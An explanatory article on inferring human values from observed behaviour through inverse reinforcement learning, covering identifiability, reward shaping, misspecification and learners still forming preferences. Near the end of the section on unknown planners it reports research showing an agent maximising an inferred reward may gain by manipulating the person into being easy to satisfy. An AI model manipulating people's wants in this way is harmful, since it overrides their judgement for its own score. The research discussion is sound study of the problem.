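# Learning Human Values by Watching: What Autonomous Agents Can Infer from Continuous Observation of Behaviour

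## What an observer sees and what it must infer

Value learning from observation is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to infer what people want, what they value and which rules they live by from what they do. People find it hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can follow, but they act on it all day. Most of the technical work is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action to represent what that person is after. Economists reached much the same mathematics by a different route, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both lines of work.

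Suppose a household assistant with a camera in the kitchen records that its owner, Ana, eats no lunch on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. She may be dieting, working through lunch to finish a report, keeping a religious fast, or out of money. The recording is the same in all four cases. The economist Amartya Sen used a similar example in his theory of well-being. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Sen's Capability Approach*, someone who fasts and someone who starves can be in the same nutritional state, but only the person fasting has chosen not to eat.

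### Action, preference, value and norm

An observer might want to know what Ana will do next, what she prefers, what she values, or which norms she follows. The answers differ with each explanation of the missing lunches.

| Why Ana skips lunch | Next action | Preference | Value | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | Skips until she reaches a target weight | Refuses a free sandwich, might take a salad | Health, or looks | Perhaps a local ideal of thinness |
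| Deadline | Skips until Friday | Eats a sandwich if someone brings it to her desk | Doing the job well, or keeping it | Perhaps a rule at work about lateness |
| Fast | Skips until the fast ends | Refuses all food until evening | Devotion | A religious rule that others share |
| Poverty | Skips until payday | Takes any food on offer | The missed meal shows none | None about food |

Predicting a person's next action requires the least inference. Someone who has skipped lunch three days in a row will probably skip it on the fourth, whatever the reason, and a program can predict this just by counting past behaviour. The prediction fails once the reason no longer applies, because the count contains no information about reasons.

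A preference is what a person would choose or rank higher, whether or not it is good for them or right. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri warns in *Diagnosing Norms* against equating it with liking. Someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it chooses vanilla, and so prefers vanilla, all things considered. In that sense Ana prefers to skip lunch in every row of the table, including the last, where she is saving her money for rent. The rows differ in what she would do if she had other options, which an observer that only watches can't learn until someone offers her the sandwich.

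A value is something a person considers worth pursuing across many situations. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) represents each value as a reward function, which defines what counts as, say, healthy in a given setting. A person's "value system" is the set of weights that person puts on these rewards. Two people can therefore agree on what is healthy but differ on how much health matters compared with finishing a report. An observer can infer little about these weights from a skipped lunch, which could serve health, ambition or devotion equally well. It would also have to notice, for example, that Ana takes the stairs, or that she stays late at work in months with no deadline. The method starts from a list of values that someone has drawn up for the setting, so the observer does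 not have to discover that people care about devotion.

A norm is a shared rule about what one must, may or must not do, usually upheld by approval and blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) counts both the ban on theft and the unwritten rule about how close to stand to someone in conversation as norms. Ana's fast looks like the clearest case in the table, but it may not be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. She reserves that term for conduct that depends on what other people do and expect, and points out that a person may keep Jewish dietary laws whether or not other Jews do. Whether Ana's fast is a social norm in this sense depends on whether she would go on fasting if her family stopped, which the kitchen camera has not recorded.

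The difference matters to anyone who acts on the inference. Bicchieri imagines two groups that look identical in marrying off their daughters at puberty, but only one does so because its members believe their religion demands it. Safe schools and payments for attendance might change behaviour in the group without the religious belief but meet much stronger resistance in the other. It would help an observer here to see a sanction, which is a reaction that rewards keeping a norm or punishes breaking it. If Ana's mother frowns when Ana reaches for the bread, the observer gets a kind of evidence that missed lunches can't provide, however many there are.

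### States, rewards and imperfect choices

To make inferences like these by calculation, researchers describe a person's life as a series of states and actions. A state s is the situation at one moment (noon, hungry, report half written) and an action a is something the person can do in it. A policy is a rule that says how likely the person is to take each action in each state. The reward function r(s,a) gives the immediate payoff of an action, and the transition probability p(s′|s,a) says how likely each next state s′ is. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks payoffs that come later: a reward two steps away counts γ² times its face value. (Rawat and Rust follow the economists and write β for the discount factor, a letter which most work on IRL uses for something else.)

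Immediate payoff alone would never explain a skipped lunch. The quantity that does is the action value Q(s,a), the payoff of taking action a now plus the discounted payoff of acting as well as possible from then on:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

The sum is over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available to the person in each one. Suppose eating lunch is worth 2 to Ana but makes her report late, and a late report adds nothing. If she skips lunch, she gets a reward of −1 from hunger, then 5 one step later from the finished report. With γ = 0.8, eating has a Q of 2 and skipping has a Q of −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3, so she should skip. With γ = 0.5, the discounted value of the report falls to 2.5 and the Q of skipping to 1.5, so she should eat.

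People don't always take the better option, so the observer needs a rule for how wants turn into imperfect choices. The usual one is the Boltzmann rule, which *Human irrationality* describes as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference (2021):

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

Someone who follows this rule is Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but not always, and β sets how reliably they do so. Suppose Q is 3 for skipping and 2 for eating. At β = 0, Ana is equally likely to do either. At β = 1 she skips with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or 73 percent, and at β = 3 she skips with probability 95 percent. As β grows without limit, the probability that she skips approaches 100 percent.

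To infer Ana's values, the observer applies the rule in reverse. It compares the hypothesis that the report is worth 5 to her with a rival on which it is worth 2.5, so that skipping lunch has a Q of 1 and eating still has a Q of 2. At β = 1, each skipped lunch has a probability of 27 percent under the rival. Three in a row are about 20 times likelier if the report is worth 5, so an observer that began with even odds ends up about 95 percent sure that it is. If the observer had thought Ana erratic and assumed β = 0.2, the same three days would have made it only 65 percent sure. How much it learns from her behaviour therefore depends on how competent it takes her to be, which it has usually had to assume too. The comparison also doesn't address the possibility that Ana is fasting or dieting. If devotion gives skipping the same advantage in Q as the report does, the relative odds of those two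 explanations are the same after thirty skipped lunches as after three.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what the randomness in the rule represents. Rawat and Rust explain that economists attribute it to things the observer cannot see, and assume the person chooses perfectly well given that private information. The first Bayesian work on IRL, by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, treated it as error. Suppose Ana eats on Thursday despite her deadline. On the error reading she made a mistake, while on the economists' reading something happened that the observer didn't see, perhaps an email extending the deadline. An assistant meant to help her should respond differently in the two cases.

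Real people may follow neither version. Researchers use the term "misspecification" for an error in the observer's assumptions about how wants lead to actions. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Laidlaw and Dragan warn that if the Boltzmann rule cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can use it to recover the right reward from behaviour alone.

### The inverse problem

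Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that maximises that reward. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the inverse problem. The observer has measurements of a person's behaviour over time and of what that person could sense, along with a model of the physical world they act in, and must find the reward function they are optimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for this problem. Two assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, while the third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories, which is closer to the situation in Ana's kitchen. Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that persists in the field, and suggested choosing one under which the observed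 policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

Later methods mostly work by trial and correction. In the version Rawat and Rust describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which for Ana might be hours spent hungry and pages written. The program starts with provisional weights, computes how a Boltzmann-like chooser with those weights would behave, and compares the predicted totals of each feature with the observed ones. If Ana goes hungry for longer than predicted, the program reduces the penalty on hunger and tries again, until the totals match. It must solve Ana's whole planning problem again in every round, so the classic form of the method needs a small, fully listed set of states and known transition probabilities. Newer methods relax these requirements. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where a reward function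 with 360 million parameters was fitted to 110 million trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

A simpler approach is to copy the behaviour. Behavioural cloning, the plainest form of imitation learning, fits a policy directly to pairs of states and actions and doesn't assume that the actions are any good. That is enough for many purposes, but a reward function should still apply when circumstances change, whereas a clone of Ana would go on skipping lunch on Saturday. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of an expert driver's routes through a city. A clone reproduces the turns, while IRL searches for the features that made the driver choose them. Economists want to estimate rewards for the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past behaviour contains almost no examples of what Danes would do under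 a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues, whose study Rawat and Rust describe, estimated what car owners want and then computed their choices under tax rates that nobody had tried.

The other alternative is to ask. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person judges which of two courses of action is better, and the program fits a reward function to many such judgements. The questioner can ask directly about the comparison that matters, such as a free sandwich against no lunch. But answering takes people's time, and *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) names dependence on extensive human participation as a major limitation of the approach. Watching takes none of Ana's time, though she might object to the camera.

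### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How good the inference has to be depends on what the agent will do with it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes two aims. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah defines ambitious value learning as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about. A utility function scores whole histories and is similar to a reward function. The aim is for a more capable AI system to maximise it and do better for people than they could do for themselves. Narrow value learning, the subject of *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), aims only at behaviour that people want within some domain, without guaranteeing good behaviour in situations unlike those already seen. Shah counts imitation as the simplest case and classes nearly all existing work on IRL as narrow.

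Shah treats narrowness as a matter of degree. A program that learns what food someone likes is very narrow, while one that works out a person's life goals and helps to achieve them is far more general. For Ana, the narrow task might be to stop suggesting lunch until Friday. The ambitious task would include deciding whether skipping lunch was a mistake, which is a different kind of problem. To do better than Ana by her own standards, an agent must know which of her actions express what she wants and which are errors, but her actions are not labelled as one or the other. Shah adds that people have not yet developed criteria for judging situations that nobody has met before.

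Paul Christiano draws the line a little differently in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. His range runs from learning a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes (ambitious) to learning the subgoals the person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment (narrow). A reader pointed out to Shah that an AI that only copies behaviour counts as a narrow value learner on Shah's definition but not on Christiano's. Shah agreed that the wordings differ but thought they described the same thing, since an AI that copied well enough would have to learn the subgoals anyway. That seems fair when the AI has a long and varied record of behaviour to copy, but less so when it has seen only three lunches.

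### From demonstrations to a stream

Most of these methods were developed for demonstrations, in which someone who knows how to do a task does it several times and the observer receives each attempt as a list of states and actions. Even work on longer relationships tends to keep the tasks separate. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that acts for a human in one task after another and receives a demonstration each time its choice surprises the human. A stream of experience is one continuous sequence of observations and actions, not divided into tasks. An observer of such a stream can still learn online, updating its estimate as each observation arrives instead of waiting for a complete data set. It can keep the result in a user model, a description of one person built from that person's behaviour. But it lacks several things that a demonstration provides.

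An observer must infer where a task begins and ends. Nobody tells it that Ana's deadline week began on Monday, or that Tuesday's phone call was part of her work on the report and Wednesday's was not. It must also infer which actions she took and what else she could have done. According to *IRL in General Environments*, work on IRL often leaves open how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions, and how the observer is to know which actions were available. For example, an observer can notice that Ana skipped lunch only if it already expects people to eat at noon. And if her fridge is empty and she has no money, she could not have eaten, so a method that assumes she could will wrongly infer that she prefers to go hungry.

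The observer also sees only part of Ana's life, because the camera covers the kitchen but not her bank account, her inbox or the café where she may have eaten at eleven. Over months, Ana will change. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that IRL assumes people act roughly optimally from the start, when in practice they are often still learning what they like, as when a film viewer tries several genres before settling on thrillers. A person's wants can also change permanently, and an observer that averages over the whole record will then get that person's current wants wrong.

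But a stream shows the same person in changing circumstances, which a set of demonstrations of one task does not. If the assistant keeps watching, it may see Ana eat a large meal after sunset, or go back to sandwiches the day after the report is submitted. It would learn more from either than from another week of skipped lunches. Some researchers go further and propose agents that operate in such a stream for their whole existence.

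Evidence on how much an observer can infer comes from mathematical proofs, simulations, robot trials, a laboratory experiment with people playing a cooking game, and field studies of assistants that watch a person's screen. Evidence on norms comes from tests of whether systems learn social rules by watching, and from philosophical argument about whether behaviour can show what people ought to do.

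## Proofs about what a complete record of behaviour leaves undecided

Suppose the camera in Ana's kitchen recorded her whole life. If she returned to every situation often enough, the observer could learn her policy by counting how often she took each action in each state, and learn the transition probabilities the same way. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from this ideal case to set aside the problem of too little data and study identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would settle which hypothesis is true. The observer can predict everything Ana does in her present circumstances but still can't be certain what she wants. How much doubt remains depends on what it already knows about how she makes decisions.

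### Different rewards, same behaviour

Reduce Ana's life to two states, Home and Office, and let her stay or move at each step. Suppose first that she doesn't care where she is, so that every reward is zero. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing the behaviour it leads to, which they called potential shaping. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and add this to the reward for every step from s to s′:

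F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let γ = 0.9, Φ(Home) = 0 and Φ(Office) = 10. Going to the office now adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to Ana's reward. Each later step there subtracts 1, since 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and going home subtracts 10. If she goes to the office and stays forever, the discounted total from Home is 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0. If she goes and comes straight back, it is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The total is 0 for every route from Home and −10 for every route from the Office, because the γΦ(s′) in one step cancels the discounted −Φ(s) in the next.

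The addition is therefore the same for every option Ana has in a given state, so it can't change which one is better. It also can't change how often she errs, because the Boltzmann rule depends only on differences in Q between actions. Ana would leave the same record whether she was indifferent to the office or loved arriving but disliked every hour there. The same addition could be made to any other reward she might have without changing her behaviour.

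Cao and colleagues prove how large this ambiguity is. They use a close relative of the Boltzmann rule, in which a person choosing now allows for the randomness of their own later choices. Take any policy that gives every action some chance, and any function v that assigns a value to each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here π is the policy and λ corresponds to 1/β. The record determines π but does not restrict v. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom. Ana's two states and two actions give four unknown rewards and two observed probabilities.

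Setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the policy. At β = 1, a gap of 1 in Q made Ana skip lunch 73 percent of the time. The logarithms are −0.31 for skipping and −1.31 for eating, so the gap is again 1. Under this reward, Ana skips lunch because she finds eating it slightly more unpleasant than going without, not because she is working towards a report. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) takes this log-policy reward as one representative of the whole class and uses a normalisation to pick out a unique reward. A normalisation is a convention, such as setting the payoff of one action to zero, so it gives everyone the same answer without adding evidence about Ana.

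*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, where the only additional ambiguity is that rewards can differ on events of zero probability. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is", but also gives a condition under which it disappears. If Ana's reward depends only on where she is and never on what she does, the observer can often recover it up to a constant. In the example, shaping adds 9 for leaving Home and 0 for staying, so the shaped reward depends on what she does and the observer can reject it. To do so, the observer has to assume that Ana neither likes nor dislikes the commute itself.

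An observer can also prefer rewards with a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out all the rewards that fit a policy, then searches among them for ones that are sparse or combine a few basic patterns. Such a search would choose the indifferent Ana over the one who loves arriving, which is a sensible guess but would be wrong about anyone who does love arriving.

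### When the ambiguity matters

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat ambiguity about the reward as harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. If the observer only wants to plan for Ana in the town where it watched her, ambiguity due to potential shaping is harmless, because potential shaping leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

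It fails when circumstances change. Suppose the observer has stored the 9 as the payoff for boarding the bus at home. One day the bus drives round the block and drops Ana back at her door. Each trip still earns the stored reward of 9, so an assistant might send her round all day. The observer could instead attach the 9 to boarding the bus and arriving at the office, but the record contains no bus trips that end at home, so it doesn't determine what such a trip is worth. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's results have different probabilities in the new setting, then for any expected payoff, some reward fits the old record perfectly and gives the action that payoff in the new setting. They note that this strong form of the theorem requires rewards that can depend on the state an action leads to.

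Watching the same person in two settings can resolve this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if an observer knows Ana's policy under two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities, and her reward is the same in both, it can recover the reward up to a constant. The settings must differ enough that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves her policy the same in both. In the Home and Office example, the additions that cancel at γ = 0.9 are worth 9 − 1 = 8 at γ = 0.5, so Ana would go to the office more often if she cared about them than if she were indifferent.

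Similar settings help much less. At γ = 0.89 the additions come to only about 0.9, which an observer with a finite record could easily mistake for noise. Cao and colleagues likewise note that their equations amplify small errors in the estimated policy when the two settings are close. It's also hard to see how anyone would observe behaviour under two discount factors, since Ana can't adjust hers on request and a more patient colleague may want different things. Changes in the world are a more realistic source of different settings, and a long record contains many, such as bus strikes and house moves. The observer must still assume that Ana's wants stayed the same throughout, and that she already knew what they were.

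*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates two causes of ambiguity about the reward. The first is representational, since adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number never changes which behaviour is best. The second is experimental, and an observer that can choose the settings can remove it quickly. The number of settings it needs to learn a reward on d states to an accuracy of ε grows only with log(d/ε), so squaring the number of states roughly doubles the part that depends on d. An assistant that only watches can't rearrange Ana's town to create those settings. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for identifying a reward from two or three people who share it but live in different settings. Rawat and Rust also report a 2022 proof that an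 observer with sufficiently varied settings can predict behaviour in new ones even if it hasn't fully recovered the reward.

Asking Ana questions removes some of the ambiguity that watching leaves. If she compares the single step of arriving at the office with a single step at home, her answer depends on whether she loves arriving or is indifferent to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between short episodes determine the reward for everything that can actually happen, provided her answers have Boltzmann noise. The noise helps because how often she contradicts herself shows how strong her preferences are, whereas error-free answers would show only their order. They warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Comparisons between whole lives that start in the same place would leave the ambiguity from shaping, because the amounts it adds to the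 reward cancel again.

| What the observer has, without limit | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational choices in one setting | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Boltzmann-rational choices in one setting | Potential shaping, and how a payoff divides among the possible results of an action |
| Choices in two sufficiently different settings, with the same reward | A constant added to every payoff |
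| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of short episodes | Payoffs for steps that cannot happen |

### When the observer does not know how Ana decides

All of these results assume that the observer knows how Ana turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward R and a planner p, a function that maps a reward to a policy and contains all of a person's skill, bias and clumsiness. The observer knows the policy π and looks for a planner and a reward such that p(R) = π.

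Every possible reward belongs to some such pair, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce π anyway. In the earlier example, Ana's report is worth 5. Suppose for simplicity that she always skips lunch before a deadline. At least four very different pairs produce that behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | Why Ana skips lunch | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action | R | Skipping has a Q of 3, eating a Q of 2 | Help her finish the report |
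| Picks the worst action | −R | Skipping is worth −3, eating −2 | Keep her hungry and stop the report |
| Follows a fixed habit | 0 everywhere | She would skip whatever she wanted | Nothing, since no outcome is better |
| Takes the largest immediate payoff | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Skipping pays 1 | Keep her doing what she already does |

This problem is worse than potential shaping because observing Ana in more settings doesn't help. The rational Ana and her anti-rational double would react to a bus strike in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show that if an agent acts without any assumption about rationality, then whatever policy it follows, some reward consistent with the record makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

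When many explanations fit, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward must produce π. This step takes very little code, so no pair can be much shorter than π itself. The habit pair consists of π plus an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is about as short as a pair can be. The pair that rewards Ana for whatever she does needs only a few more lines, and adding two minus signs turns the intended pair into the anti-rational one. A preference for short programs therefore gives no good reason to reject any of these pairs.

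Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the intended pair is longer than these rivals, because it must record which of Ana's choices are mistakes and how serious each one is. They doubt that π contains this information. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone who calls this effect a bias has to say how large it is in each case. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds in response to argument.

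This last step is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and there is reason to doubt it. A list of what Ana would do in every possible situation would be enormous, and the shortest program that generates it may well work by storing her goals and a method for pursuing them. The intended pair would then be close to the shortest after all. But the habit pair could contain the same program with one extra line to discard the reward, so the two would be roughly the same length, and choosing by length wouldn't single out the intended pair. The anti-rational pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. The choice of programming language matters too, since someone could design a language in which the intended pair is the shortest of all. The argument needs a language in which simple operations, such as changing a sign, take little code, which seems a fair requirement.

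One might also object that the same argument applies to physics. A physicist who divides the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions could put nearly everything into one of them, and that is no reason to give up on physics. Perhaps physicists also rely on more than simplicity. In any case, someone who only wants to predict what Ana will do can use any of the four pairs, but an assistant that wants to help her has to act on the reward alone, and the four rewards call for incompatible actions.

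The stronger reply is that a few modest assumptions rule out the worst pairs. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β already excludes the anti-rational Ana and the Ana with a fixed habit. A commenter on *reward learning summary* proposes a looser assumption. Each planner is scored by the average reward it would earn across randomly chosen reward functions, and high scorers are treated as more likely to exist. The anti-rational planner scores very low, but a perfect planner scores highest, so an observer that relies heavily on the score will take Ana's mistakes for things she wanted. The observer has to decide how much weight to give the score, and Ana's behaviour can't determine that weight. Assuming instead a simple reward and a planner that pursues it well tends to identify means instead of ends. Ana's record may fit "earn money" better than whatever she wants the money for.

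Modest assumptions may well be enough for practical use. An assistant deciding whether to suggest lunch can safely assume that Ana is mostly competent at feeding herself, and if it is wrong, she can ignore the suggestion. Ambitious value learning needs more assumptions, because knowing that most of Ana's choices are sound doesn't reveal which ones are errors. Shah introduces Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, by asking whether a machine could learn a person's biases and reward together, and gives the answer as "Not without more assumptions."

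Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the problem to Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be. People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set of them would let an observer infer the rest from data.

The same assumptions determine what counts as manipulation. A complete policy includes what Ana does after someone has put pressure on her. If advertisements lead her to buy sandwiches, her behaviour fits both a pair in which she is a competent shopper who now wants sandwiches and a pair in which her wants are unchanged but the advertisements have overridden her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent maximising her inferred reward may have a reason to exploit this ambiguity. Even if it assigns a low probability to her new behaviour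 reflecting what she wants, it can increase its expected reward by making her very easy to satisfy.

### When the observer's model is slightly wrong

In practice an observer assumes some model of Ana, and that model will be wrong somewhere. Steinhardt and Evans give examples in which the error comes from ordinary parts of the model that have little to do with her reward, such as the record of her actions. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, software that labels video will record a punch, and IRL will treat it as evidence of what the pilot values. Philosophers and neuroscientists could argue about whether a reflex is such evidence, but labelling it as an action assumes that it is before any inference begins.

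A complete record of behaviour also leaves undecided what the person knows. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they like walking and miss that they wanted a drink. An observer that assumes people never forget may infer that someone who keeps resetting a forgotten password enjoys resetting it. A person who takes a useless drug may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

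Steinhardt and Evans also ran IRL on a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task. The task takes the same effort on any day, and waiting makes the eventual reward very slightly smaller, so a rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. Alice does it on the last day. The first model treated her as rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to finishing the task mattering less to her than the effort, and an assistant using it might have deleted the task from her calendar the next day. When she did the work, the model's estimate of how much she cared only returned to about where it started, because the model now explained the whole sequence as noise. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, under which effort today weighs much more than the same effort tomorrow. It never assigned a high probability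 to her not caring.

The proofs about shaping have a similar weakness because they discount payoffs by the same factor γ at every step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that all earlier work on the question did the same, and studies people who discount in other ways.

Long plans make such errors harder to detect. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. An observer that assumes this person loves boredom predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. One that understands the goal could predict every day correctly, but a small mistake about how the work leads to the goal may lower its accuracy below 99 percent. A method that selects for accurate prediction will then choose the wrong account. They also note that most available data consists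 of short snapshots of many people. Where long records of one person exist, they cover mainly life online, so they might show a student reading course notes every day but omit the exam. Continuous observation would fill that gap, but the observer would also have to model longer plans correctly.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) answer much of the mathematical question of how much error an observer can tolerate when it interprets behaviour by a different rule from the one that produced it. An observer that assumes people choose perfectly can tolerate no deviation from that assumption. An observer that assumes the Boltzmann rule can tolerate more. It will still find the best actions if Ana errs in some other pattern, as long as she tries every action occasionally and takes the best action most often in every state. Procrastinators fail that condition,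 because on most days they do the wrong thing. If the observer wants to rank all policies correctly and not just find the best one, it can be wrong only about β. With a complete record, a wrong β only stretches or shrinks the whole reward function, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Skalse and Abate also found that a wrong discount factor γ or wrong transition probabilities break the guarantee. They required the best policies under the inferred and true rewards to match exactly, and supposed that a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, checked this using a distance between rewards that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. If the assumed γ is even slightly wrong, the observer can't guarantee an error below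 0.5, which they describe as very large.

The Home and Office example shows how this can happen. Raising Φ(Office) to 1,000 means that arriving adds 900 and each later step subtracts 100. At γ = 0.9 these additions still cancel, so an observer that assumes 0.9 can include them in its estimate without changing the fit. If Ana's true γ is 0.89, they are worth about 91 to her, far more than the 5 for her report. An error about the world can have the same effect. If a late bus is worth 900 and a punctual one −100, the expected payoff is 0 when one bus in ten is late, but 10 when the true rate is 11 percent.

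Small errors in the observed policy can cause similar problems. Skalse and Abate prove that under any continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann rule, rewards that are almost opposite can produce almost identical policies. The simplest case is a person with a very weak preference. Someone who chooses tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time and someone who does so 49.9 percent of the time have opposite preferences, but no realistic record of their choices would distinguish them.

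These theorems concern guarantees over every reward that the observer is willing to consider, including absurd ones, such as Ana getting 900 units of delight from a late bus. If she skips lunch 73 percent of the time and the observer records 72, its estimate of the gap in Q moves only from about 1 to 0.94. Skalse and Abate agree that a narrower set of candidate rewards might avoid some of their results, as long as it still contains the true reward. Choosing such a set again requires the observer to start with an assumption about people. Skalse and Abate recommend combining IRL with other data and examining any inferred reward carefully before using it.

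Experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the worst cases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes work by Chan and colleagues, who tested IRL with many models of human bias drawn from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Skalse and Abate still doubt that anyone will completely remove ambiguity and misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains.

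## Proofs about watching a person who is still learning

An observer that learns Ana's policy by counting her actions assumes that she has only one policy. When she joins a film streaming service, she tries comedies, documentaries and a musical before settling on thrillers, so her first month is a poor guide to her tastes. A continuous record will contain many such months, because people keep taking up new things. They may not yet know what they like, or they may know but be unable to get it yet. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of a person who gets quicker at showing a robot a task as they learn how things move. Researchers who collect demonstrations often let people practise first, but an observer that never stops watching records the practice too.

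### A learner and a predictor

Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the situation in terms of a learner and a predictor. The learner acts and finds out what reward each action brings. The predictor sees the states and actions but never the rewards, and must estimate the learner's true reward function R* at every step. If the same genres are on offer every evening, a model of Ana's film choices needs only one state. With several states, the predictor estimates the action values Q instead. R* stays fixed, and only Ana's skill in pursuing it changes.

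Proving anything about the predictor requires an assumption about how Ana learns, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues try two. One is that she is a no-regret learner. Her regret is the total reward she would have had from watching her best genre every time, minus the total she got. She is a no-regret learner if her regret after T films is at most f(T), for some f that grows more slowly than T. If f(T) = √T, her average regret is at most 0.1 per film after 100 films and 0.01 after 10,000. The condition doesn't specify how she achieves this.

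Under the other assumption, Ana applies the Boltzmann rule to her current estimate of the rewards, which approaches R* over time. Because β stays fixed, she still occasionally watches a documentary long after she knows that she prefers thrillers.

There are three ways to score the predictor, each summed over all T steps. Best-response error is the reward Ana would lose if someone always chose for her the option the predictor ranks highest. KL divergence compares the policies of two Boltzmann choosers, one with the estimated reward and one with the true reward. If they take action a with probabilities p(a) and q(a), the divergence is the sum of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) over all actions, which is zero only when the policies match. The strictest measure is the distance between the estimated and true rewards, such as the largest error for any genre. If a total grows more slowly than T, the average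 error per step approaches zero.

| Error measure | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | At most 1 + f(T) with one state | Conjecture |
| KL divergence | Can grow in proportion to T | Conjecture |
| Distance between rewards | Can grow in proportion to T | Average error dies away, given β and enough variety |

### What a no-regret learner reveals

Finding a good recommendation for a no-regret learner is easy. The predictor assigns a reward of 1 to the genre Ana watched last and 0 to every other genre, so it recommends the same genre again. Each recommendation is exactly as good as her previous choice. Because rewards are between 0 and 1, the total error is at most her regret plus 1 for the first evening, when the predictor has to guess. If f(T) = √T, the total error over 10,000 films is at most 101.

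With |S| states, the predictor repeats the last action she took in each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound of |S| + f(T), where the |S| term allows one guess per state. The bound seems to require that a wrong guess loses no more than a single step's reward. That is reasonable for films, but not for a decision like resigning from a job, where one mistake can affect everything that follows.

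The predictor's reward function, which rewards Ana for whatever she does, contains nothing about why she likes thrillers or how much. It is also one of the functions Armstrong and Mindermann used to show how little behaviour reveals.

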